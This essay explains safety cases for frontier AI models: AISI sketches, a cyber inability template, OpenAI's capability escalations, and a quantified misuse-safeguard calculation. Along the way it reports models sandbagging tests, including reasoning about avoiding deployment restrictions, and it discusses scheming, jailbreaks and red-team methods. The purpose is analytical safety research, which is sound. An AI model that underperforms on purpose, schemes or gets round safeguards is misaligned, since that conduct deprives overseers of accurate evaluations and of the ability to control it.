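# Draft safety cases for frontier AI, the flaws they have exposed, and whether a sound one can be made

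## What a safety case is and why researchers draft them before they can be completed

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies in the nuclear, aviation and rail industries write them, often because regulators require one before granting a licence. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have also been writing them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are most concerned that people might use a model to do harm on a very large scale, for instance by building a biological weapon, or that a model might itself act in ways its developer can no longer control.

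Researchers present most of these AI safety cases as drafts. They write out the argument they would like to be able to make, mark where evidence is missing, and look for the step most likely to fail. They still disagree about whether such drafts can be developed into a sound safety case for a very capable model.

### The parts of a safety case

A common definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 describes a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case that a system is safe" for one application in one environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, adopted this wording when it announced its own work on safety cases in August 2024. The restriction to one application in one environment matters a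 good deal for AI, because a case for a model that people can reach only through a monitored online service does not cover the same model once its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download.

AI companies already publish test results with each new model, but in a safety case the developer must also explain why its evidence is enough to show that the model is safe. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 40 percent of a set of virology questions correctly and refused nearly every request for help with a dangerous pathogen. A reader still has to work out whether 40 percent is low, whether the questions test anything a terrorist would need to know, and whether a more patient tester would have got past the refusals. In a safety case, the developer has to answer those questions and show its reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier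 AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices the developer followed is a safety case, because neither explains why the information is enough. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope (which system, under what conditions), objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments and evidence. In their made-up example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The case lapses once the model has improved by more than a stated buffer, such as a year's expected gains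 from better prompting. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that the example is sound, and it is hard to see what test of a chatbot could measure a risk that small. They expect early cases to use rougher objectives, such as keeping the model below a certain level of capability.

An example may help with the rest of the vocabulary. The danger and the test in it come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the first long treatments of the subject, but the evidence is invented. The danger is that a model might operate independently on the internet, earning money and paying for its own servers.

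- Top claim: this model will not establish itself on the internet outside its developer's control.
  - Sub-claim 1: any model able to do that could also open an account, unaided, on a website that pays for small online jobs.
    - Evidence: a report by a red team (testers who take the attacker's side) that went through the ways a model could support itself and judged every one of them to be harder than opening the account.
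  - Sub-claim 2: this model cannot open such an account, even after training on examples of people doing it.
    - Evidence: records of several hundred attempts, before and after the training, all of which failed.
      - Defeater: the examples showed only one way of opening an account, and the model may be able to do it in another way.

A claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is the facts at the bottom, and the argument is the reasoning that joins them. Here the argument is that if every model that can do the dangerous thing can also do the easy thing, and this model cannot do the easy thing, then it cannot do the dangerous thing. The argument needs both sub-claims. The defeater is a specific reason for doubt. It undermines the step from "it failed" to "it cannot", without showing that the model *can* open an account. The developer might answer by training on more varied examples,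 or by showing that the model fails at much easier tasks too, which Clymer and colleagues call demonstrating a margin of safety. If neither works, sub-claim 2 is unsupported, and so is the top claim.

Engineers usually draw such a tree in one of two ways. Goal Structuring Notation is a kind of flow chart, with claims (called "goals") in rectangles and the strategies for justifying them in parallelograms. Claims, Arguments, Evidence is named after its three kinds of element, and "argument" here means only the justification that links a particular claim to a particular piece of evidence.

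In practice, a defeater rarely refutes a claim outright, so a reviewer also wants to know how confident the developer remains in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to measure this confidence for an argument about cyberattacks. They found it hard to quantify, but the attempt revealed ways to improve the case. They also propose a method for deciding which defeaters to investigate first, which any developer with many doubts and limited time before a release would need.

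### Four reasons why a model might be safe

The middle of the tree depends on why the developer thinks the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues sort the reasons into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security firm says the diamond is safe (deference).

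The example above is an inability argument. The developer contends that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A fuller version begins with a red team listing the strategies by which an unrestricted model, or a person using one, could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and the model fails them even after fine-tuning (further training meant to make it succeed). The developer must also defend three claims that no single test can settle. These are that the fine-tuning brought out the best the model can do (researchers call this effort elicitation), that the model will not pick up the ability after release, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues thought the last claim could be difficult to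 justify, partly because users keep improving the scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task.

In a control argument, the developer concedes that the model might do harm if left alone, and relies on restrictions such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. The structure is the same as before, except that the red team now attacks the model and its restrictions together. The red team assumes a worst case in which some users and some copies of the model follow the best strategy open to them. The argument also assumes that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the restrictions. When the feared attacker is a human user, the restrictions are usually called safeguards, and the argument is called a safeguard argument.

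A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause a catastrophe but reliably will not, and it relies only on the model's own dispositions to prevent one. To support this claim, the developer tests the model in a wide variety of circumstances and argues that it will behave the same way in use. But the public may put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Some inputs that set off disastrous behaviour may also be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear among millions of users. Worse, the model may be scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Such a model would behave well in the tests because it was waiting for a better opportunity. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling out scheming would take fundamental research advances.

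Deference differs from the other arguments because humans stop trying to judge the model themselves and rely on AI advisers that are at least as good at judging safety as human decision-makers would be. Somebody must first show that the advisers give their honest best judgement, which takes a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. The hard problem of showing that a model can be trusted therefore remains, but for a different model that is perhaps better understood.

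Clymer and colleagues graded sixteen arguments of these kinds on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would scale to stronger models. None got full marks on all three. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the core of an inability argument, did well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy could probably also do some of the dangerous tasks.

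This is why developers need different kinds of argument as models improve. Arguments from inability fail first. Arguments from control last longer, but they also depend on the model staying below some level of skill. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that a control argument treats the red team's attacks as an upper bound on what the model could do, which becomes difficult to defend once the model is about as capable as human experts. Developers are then left with arguments from trustworthiness and, after that, from deference.

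The change is already under way in some areas. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks end to end. A developer could hardly base a safety case for such a model on the claim that it lacks hacking ability.

Buhl and colleagues noticed that researchers know most about how to support inability arguments, which will be the first to stop holding. Researchers know much less about how to support the other kinds, which developers will depend on when models are more dangerous and mistakes do more harm.

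### Why write a case that nobody can finish

In its August 2024 statement, *Safety cases at AISI*, AISI said that capability tests were enough for the models of the time because they lacked the capabilities for the most severe outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For much more advanced models, it wrote, it was "not yet possible to build full safety cases", and experience with weaker models would help but not be enough. Half a year later, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues repeated in a post on the institute's website, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe.

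In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a later post that collects researchers' opinions, Clymer says that companies could build comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. This conflicts with AISI's position less than it seems to, because AISI was writing about models well beyond those of 2024, and Clymer also does not expect high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years.

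The institute's statement also described the obstacles to writing a safety case. Every approach to measuring or reducing the risk from very capable models depends on unanswered scientific or engineering questions, so anyone who writes a case today has to assume the results of experiments that haven't been run. Much of the evidence will also be negative, meaning that people looked for a flaw and found none. Such evidence counts only if there are positive grounds for thinking that the searchers were skilled enough to find a flaw and had a real incentive to do so.

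AISI also described wide disagreement among researchers about whether capable models will try to subvert safety measures at all, whether humans with AI assistance can supervise models that surpass them, and whether mathematical proofs of safety are practical for real systems. Some thought that progress might level off before the severe risks arrived. The institute itself was unsure how much formal structure a safety case for AI should have. The February 2025 post added problems of method, such as how to word the top claim. It also raised a technical worry that recurs in many of the drafts, that future models might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on capability tests.

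AISI proposed writing safety cases before they can be completed, in an incomplete form that it calls a sketch. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one particular system, with assumptions stated where evidence is missing. Other writers call it a prototype safety case. A template is more general: a reusable outline of claims and evidence that a developer fills in for a particular model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. A full safety case would support every step with evidence rather than guesses.

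AISI argued for guessing at details before the facts are known, because readers can find the holes in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument. Its example was a safety case that relies on a red team's failure to break a control system. Stated generally, this argument leaves little to object to. Once the details are filled in, readers can ask what kind of work the model is doing, which control mechanisms surround it, and whether the red team may try one jailbreak after another or gets a single attempt. The answers could determine whether the control system holds.

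The gaps in a draft show where research is needed. AISI wanted its sketches to help plan for models that did not yet exist, including deciding which safety methods needed the most work. By May 2025 its alignment team, which works to reduce the risk of AI systems acting harmfully outside human control, had built its whole research agenda around sketches. The team breaks a proposed safety method down into claims, arguments and evidence, looks for gaps, and turns each one into a problem that a specialist from another field could solve without knowing the rest. For instance, its sketch of a training method in which AI systems debate each other led it to treat the search for situations in which a model would misbehave as a separate problem that different groups could work on in parallel.

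AISI also presented the disagreements among researchers as a reason to start drafting. Two people who dispute whether a model is safe may be arguing about different things, and if the argument is laid out as a tree, they can at least find the node where they disagree. Buhl and colleagues similarly say that an explicit argument gives people at a company a shared set of assumptions and makes it easier to see what else fails when one safeguard stops working. Finally, AISI expected many of the lessons from drafting to carry over to later systems even if the safety methods changed.

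Buhl and colleagues also argue that writing safety cases is probably the only way to get better at writing them. They recommended that developers start with the next generation of models, first by spelling out the arguments already implicit in their published test reports. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) takes the same view of AI risk management generally. Karnofsky argues that practices as mature as those in nuclear power could easily take decades to work out, so companies should put out rough versions, notice the problems and revise. He suggests that critics complain less about the lack of rigour and ask how often a company revises its practices, and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions.

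Hilton, Buhl and colleagues addressed the proposal to AI companies in *Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper with the same main title as Clymer's. Many developers had by then published safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for handling dangerous capabilities. The frameworks contain commitments that cover all of a company's models, and Hilton and colleagues proposed using a safety case to show that a particular model meets them. The institute's accompanying post also describes a more everyday use, in which the response team can check the safety case to see whether existing safeguards already account for a new jailbreak that has appeared on social media.

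### Objections to drafting early

Work on a sketch may be wasted if its guessed details turn out to be wrong. AISI acknowledged from the start that a sketch full of guesses would apply less widely than a template, and recommended a mixture of the two. It expected the lessons from sketches to transfer, but no one has tested this properly. There is a little evidence in its favour. A commenter on the alignment team's agenda who did not expect the debate method to work out still judged that the subproblems would be broadly useful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026), which comes from the tradition of safety engineering and is quite critical of how AI researchers have approached safety cases, used existing sketches as raw material for a new case study. There would have been less to criticise and build on if the sketches had stayed general or unpublished.

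A related doubt was that progress in AI might stall, so the severe risks might never arrive. AISI replied in 2024 that, given the uncertainty, people should prepare for both outcomes. Events since then have supported that reply. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes rapid recent progress that has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.

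The more serious objection is that a safety case can reassure people without good reason. Critics in other industries have long complained of this, because an adequate safety case is very hard to write and to review. Buhl and colleagues report this criticism and admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. A draft may be worse because it looks like a complete safety case, and a busy executive may not notice which parts of the argument are missing.

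The usual reply is to label the draft clearly. AISI warned readers not to expect high confidence from the 2024 sketches. *Toward Safety Cases for AI Scheming*, an early sketch, notes that it lacks crucial details a strong case would need. Buhl and colleagues tell decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but they also want developers to promise not to release future models until a safety case has passed internal review. These recommendations are compatible if a poor safety case can stop a release but a good-looking one is not enough to justify it. A company under commercial pressure might not keep to that rule.

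Labels don't address another version of the worry, which is about the case's writer rather than its readers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views appear in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, thinks that trying to write a safety case would harm researchers' judgement, because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. He would have companies report the risks they find instead.

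Thinking about safety cases, by contrast, led Clymer to a problem that ordinary testing would miss. A model might, very rarely, turn hostile to humans and then pass on to all its other copies whatever argument had converted it. One remedy might be to run a variety of models with different faults, an idea Clymer thinks few people are considering. Both accounts could be true, since a researcher exploring what a safety case would require is in a different position from an employee who has to finish one before a launch.

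Clymer and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Outside experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and the regulator would read it alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both sides. They wanted experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case. This would counter motivated reasoning better than any disclaimer, but it requires outsiders with enough access and funding, and Buhl and colleagues pointed out that an ecosystem of such experts still had to develop.

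### The institute's programme by late 2026

AISI wanted from the start to be a hub for this research. In August 2024 it was already collaborating with two frontier AI companies and several research groups, including Apollo Research on evaluations of a model's internals, Redwood Research on control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence. It planned to write safety case sketches, bring together others who were writing them, and have people challenge the results.

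AISI has since stopped publishing its safety case work separately. The last post in its blog's safety case category dates from February 2025. In March 2025 it described its technical work as divided among safeguards, control and alignment teams, which seem to have taken over the drafting. A post about an example safety case for safeguards against misuse appeared under the heading of red-teaming in May 2025, the same month as the alignment team's agenda. The institute also began to fund work on the kind of open problem that the sketches had exposed. Its Alignment Project announced a first group of 60 funded projects in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million, though safety cases were probably not the reason for all of it.

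By October 2026 the institute was emphasizing technical best practice. It wrote that risks were now emerging during a model's development and not only after its release. It wanted to work out the most urgently needed practices with developers, as a possible basis for formal standards later, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

OpenAI has since begun using the term. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". *Guardrails for growth*, published that November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists safety evidence before release and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps to fill.

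## Two drafts about misuse: the model cannot help an attacker, or safeguards stop it

A developer can argue that people will not use its model to cause a disaster because the model cannot help them (an inability argument) or, once the model has dangerous capabilities, because safeguards will stop them (a safeguard argument). Google DeepMind described both forms in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and researchers have written a detailed draft of each. The inability draft is about hacking. The safeguard draft does not specify the danger, although some of its evidence is about pathogens and its timescales suit a biological attack better than a cyberattack.

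### The cyber template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues chose hacking for their 2024 template because researchers already understood fairly well how attacks happen. They chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind, and because developers were already relying on it, often implicitly, when they pointed to capability tests as a sign of safety. They drew the argument in the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, which is the simpler of the two common ones.

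The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it. Goemans and colleagues didn't set a numerical threshold, since nobody could yet measure the risk from frontier AI reliably enough to compare it with one. They then divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. A developer can test only for conventional attacks, because nobody knows what to test for with novel ones. For novel attacks, the developer promises to watch for them after release, to revise the safety case when one appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters here and leave both for a fuller case to answer: the harm might arrive faster than anyone could respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product from the market.

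For conventional attacks, the developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, naming the attacker, method and target for each. In the main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure such as the energy supply. The field calls a model's help "uplift", and the template counts it only if the model raises this person to the level of the next type of attacker, an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

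No developer can test every entry on such a list, so Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest ones. They reason that a model which cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This assumption is fair for people but riskier for AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily complete others that humans find hard. A developer might therefore rule out the attack that is easiest for a person and overlook one that is easy for the model.

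The template's definition of uplift also leaves out the number of attacks. If a model allowed an apprentice to attack a thousand companies instead of ten, it would have given no uplift by this definition, because the attacker would still be an apprentice. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion and ask for a framework that also covers the number and frequency of attacks.

### Tasks that stand in for the real thing

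Testing a model's attacks on a real power station would be dangerous, so the developer needs proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The challenges are easy to mark because the player either finds the string or doesn't.

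The rest of the argument depends on this choice, because the developer never sees the model help, or fail to help, a real attacker. It has to show that any model able to give real help would also do well on the tasks. It doesn't matter if some harmless models do well too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report published with that model, gives some support for this. OpenAI used three hacking tests and listed how each is easier or narrower than a real attack. Capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills, with no need to plan a campaign or adapt to a defender. A second test covers only web applications. The third is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a whole attack, but nobody defends the network and it contains less clutter than a real one. OpenAI concluded that doing well on all three is necessary for a high level of hacking ability but not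 sufficient. If so, failing any of them is decent evidence that a model is safe, but passing all three is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous.

However, these tests measure the model on its own. A criminal who is good at planning but bad at finding flaws may need a model only to find them, and the two together could carry out an attack that neither could manage alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety researchers to measure this directly, as the extra harm a person can do with a model beyond what conventional tools allow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes such a result from biology. People without a scientific background wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet.

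Such studies are expensive, and volunteers do not share real attackers' motives or practical constraints. Goemans and colleagues admit that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from these studies.

The developer also has to decide what score is too high. In the template, this is the score an apprentice would get without the model's help, so non-experts and apprentices have to attempt the same challenges with only an internet search. There are two defeaters at this step. Commercial pressure might tempt evaluators to pick tasks the model is bad at, and adding up scores can hide what a model could do by combining its skills. An outside check on the choice of tasks would help with the first problem, but it is less clear what would help with the second.

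### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Even a well-chosen task gives a misleadingly low score if testers elicit the model's abilities poorly. How thorough they need to be depends on the attacker. A bored data analyst will probably type questions into a chat window, whereas a government can train the model further and build its own software around it. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools and scaffolding, fine-tune it on worked examples, and continue until more effort brings little improvement. They concede that this may still fall short, because people who discover a better method may keep it to themselves, and a state may have training data that no evaluator has seen. In both cases, they propose setting the threshold low enough to leave room for error.

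It is hard to say how much room that should be. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the scaffolding around a leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without changing the model. The amount of computing also matters. In its 2026 work on the speed of progress, the institute allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it could compare results over the years, and warned that this limit understates what the models can do. In its simulated networks it allowed up to 100 million, and thought that performance would probably have kept rising with more. A developer who reports a low score therefore has to show that it gave the model scaffolding and computing at least equal to an attacker's.

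Refusals cause a simpler problem, because a model that declines to answer looks much like one that doesn't know the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose, is more difficult to address. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of it, and that it mattered less for a case about misuse. They suggested fine-tuning the model on correct solutions, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding its ability, unless the solutions are poorly suited to it. By February 2026, Apollo Research had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and reported that it sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects like biology and chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning was about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo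 found this behaviour rare overall, but a developer writing an inability case now has to address it.

If the model stays below the threshold in every set-up, the developer concludes that it gives no unacceptable uplift. The template treats each claim supporting that conclusion as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues would have preferred probabilities, which Barrett and colleagues later found very hard to assign to an argument of this type. Goemans and colleagues also thought the central difficulty for any such case might be completeness, because nobody can say how many scenarios or test set-ups are enough. AISI added that a full safety case would also need arguments about the company, for example that its staff have the right training and its safety culture is healthy.

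### How the inability argument ran out

The argument that a model cannot help with hacking failed because models got better at the tasks, not because of these weaknesses. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of its apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. Apprentice level means less than a year of experience, so this is a lower bar than the template's. But in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

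OpenAI's publications show how one company gave up this argument. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In November 2025, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* placed that model below High and predicted that models would soon reach that level. The *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* repeated both the finding and the prediction. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

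OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model belonged there, but GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three hacking tests. It completed 80 percent of the simulated network attacks, up from 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had found GPT-5.2-Codex lacking in consistency, which it measures with the web application test. The score on that test rose only from 87 to 90 percent, or roughly one more challenge out of 34. A developer's whole argument can change on a margin that small, which is a good reason to doubt any inability case that passes narrowly.

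Some evidence still suggested that the model lacked the dangerous capability. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. A developer could have used this result to defend its inability argument, but OpenAI said that it could no longer rule out the capability. Because the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, this was enough to end the argument.

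Progress was also speeding up. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and two models it tested soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of even the faster trend. If a developer left a margin of two doublings between its model and the danger line, newer models would use it up in 16 months at the older rate and in a little over nine months at the revised rate.

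A safety case may stop holding before the next model arrives. The institute received a later version of Mythos Preview under the same name, and it became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. It succeeded in six out of ten attempts on one and three out of ten on the other. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with some access to them.

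### Astra

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert judgement. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) repeated the assessment on 18 August and described pauses in training.

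By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from doubt to a finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

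OpenAI's worry about leaked answers shows how the standard of evidence changes at this point. Leaked answers raise a model's score, so they can hardly strengthen an inability argument, which relies on low scores. They matter a great deal to someone trying to show that a model is dangerous.

Inability arguments have remained usable for longer in some other areas. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI could still rule out the High level for AI self-improvement in GPT-5.3-Codex. For hacking, its case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards.

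### Measuring how long safeguards hold an attacker up

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that cannot use an inability argument, because its own tests have shown that its online AI assistant would help an attacker if it answered every request. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts, and pays people who report jailbreaks. It also updates the assistant and the filters every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it has learned about.

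Companies already had red teams attacking such safeguards, but it was hard to say what the results meant for a decision about release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which accompanied the paper, presents the draft as one way to connect red-team results to that decision. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much they slow an attacker down. They assume that the attacker is a novice working alone with less than $30,000. Such a person will spend only a limited number of weeks on the project, so time spent getting round refusals leaves less for the rest of it.

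The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent what the attacker would need to know. It then hires a red team of people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The red team tries to get the model to answer the requests and may tackle them in any order, which real attackers could not do. The developer records how many requests each member has got the model to fulfil after a given amount of time, and grades each answer from useless to as good as the unprotected model would give.

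Bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer doesn't enforce them. It tells red team members when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get a new account. The result is a curve showing how much extra time it takes to get a given number of answers.

### From time to expected deaths

Goemans and colleagues had thought a numerical risk threshold out of reach. Clymer and colleagues propose one anyway, and calculate the harm that the assistant adds in a year as follows:

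U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long different attackers keep going. The two p terms are the chances that an attacker who spends time t will succeed, with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant at all. (The paper prints the curve for the unprotected assistant in its formula for the baseline. This must be a slip, since its own definitions call for the curve without any assistant.)

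The red team's results come in through a second formula:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker using the assistant without safeguards makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes the attacker E(r) extra days.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 20 attempts a year, and a successful one kills 10,000 people on average. An attacker would make two requests a day to the unprotected assistant, and the red team finds that the safeguards add a day to each request. Each request then takes a day and a half instead of half a day, so the attacker's work takes three times as long. In 270 days, an attacker gets as far as they would have in 90 days with the unprotected assistant.

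| How long the attacker keeps going | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unprotected assistant | Chance, safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 80% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 15% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 270 days | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 1% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.0375% | 0.48% | 0.065% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 75 | 960 | 130 |

*All figures are illustrative.*

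The safeguarded assistant adds 130 − 75 = 55 expected deaths per year. Without safeguards, it would add 885. If the developer has set its limit at 100, it may release the assistant only with the safeguards.

If the experts were wrong and there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the answer is 550 and the assistant fails, even though nothing about the assistant, the safeguards or the red team's results has changed. If there are only two attempts a year, the answer is 5.5 and it passes easily. A tenfold error in the damage per success would have the same effect, and an error of less than a factor of two is enough to turn the original pass into a fail. It is hard to see how anyone could know the number of attempts that accurately, since most people who try and fail presumably tell nobody.

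Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that people should treat a safety case with caution if it depends heavily on the details. They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. They also suggest choosing pessimistic values, but recognize that a developer who does this everywhere will end up "crying wolf" and restricting models that are safe enough.

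The calculation is more reliable as a comparison. In the example, the safeguards remove 94 percent of the added deaths, whatever the number of attempts or the damage from each. A developer could use this when setting the limit. Clymer and colleagues want safeguards to reduce the risk to about that of a less capable model without safeguards. If the developer calculates the weaker model's risk with the same estimates of attempts and damage, an error in either estimate will affect both risks equally and won't change the result of the comparison. Someone would still have to decide whether the weaker model was safe enough.

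### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas depend on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts is fixed, which means the assistant never leads anyone to try who would not have tried without it. Another is that attempts are independent, although a jailbreak that one attacker posts online helps all the others.

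The biggest problem for the draft is universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute has found one in every system it has tested. Safeguards have improved. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But the invented example assumed that an attacker would spend a day on each request, and a universal jailbreak has to be found only once. Suppose a novice takes a month to find one, after which every request goes through. If the chances of success rise evenly between the rows of the table, the assistant then adds roughly 520 deaths per year, more than five times the limit.

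Clymer and colleagues answer that the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak within a day or so, before the attacker has got much out of it. They built this into the red team's test, where the developer updates its defences after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The safety case then depends less on how hard the safeguards are to break than on how quickly the developer notices that somebody has broken them.

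In the draft, the developer keeps its red team working after release and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and total failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers with free use of the assistant still had a lot of work to do. They assumed that news of the failure wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

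Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be much too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave fast-moving dangers as an open problem. They also expect this type of case to be hard to make where a few answers are enough to do great harm, or where there are too many routes to harm for any set of requests to represent. Hacking with a model like Astra may well have all of these features. If so, the best-developed argument from safeguards is poorly suited to hacking, the area where developers can least plausibly argue that their models cannot help an attacker.

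The calculation leaves out other parts of the safety case. The developer has to claim that the assistant is dangerous only when novices follow one particular route, which excludes skilled groups and governments. It also claims that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, and supports this with a single sentence. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for the model's assumptions and the estimates that go into it. In the example, a tenfold error in one of those estimates was enough to reverse the verdict.

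### Safeguards on a model that needs them

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra resembles this draft but lacks its final calculation. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also described filters, monitoring, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but did not estimate how much risk remained.

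A refusal rate is hard to turn into the kind of evidence that Clymer and colleagues wanted. If every try had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get past Astra and two or three to get past Sol. That is a real improvement, but 12 tries might take an afternoon. In practice, tries are not independent, and an attacker who keeps trying may be banned. Only a test that includes bans and measures how long attackers take to succeed could show how much protection the improvement adds.

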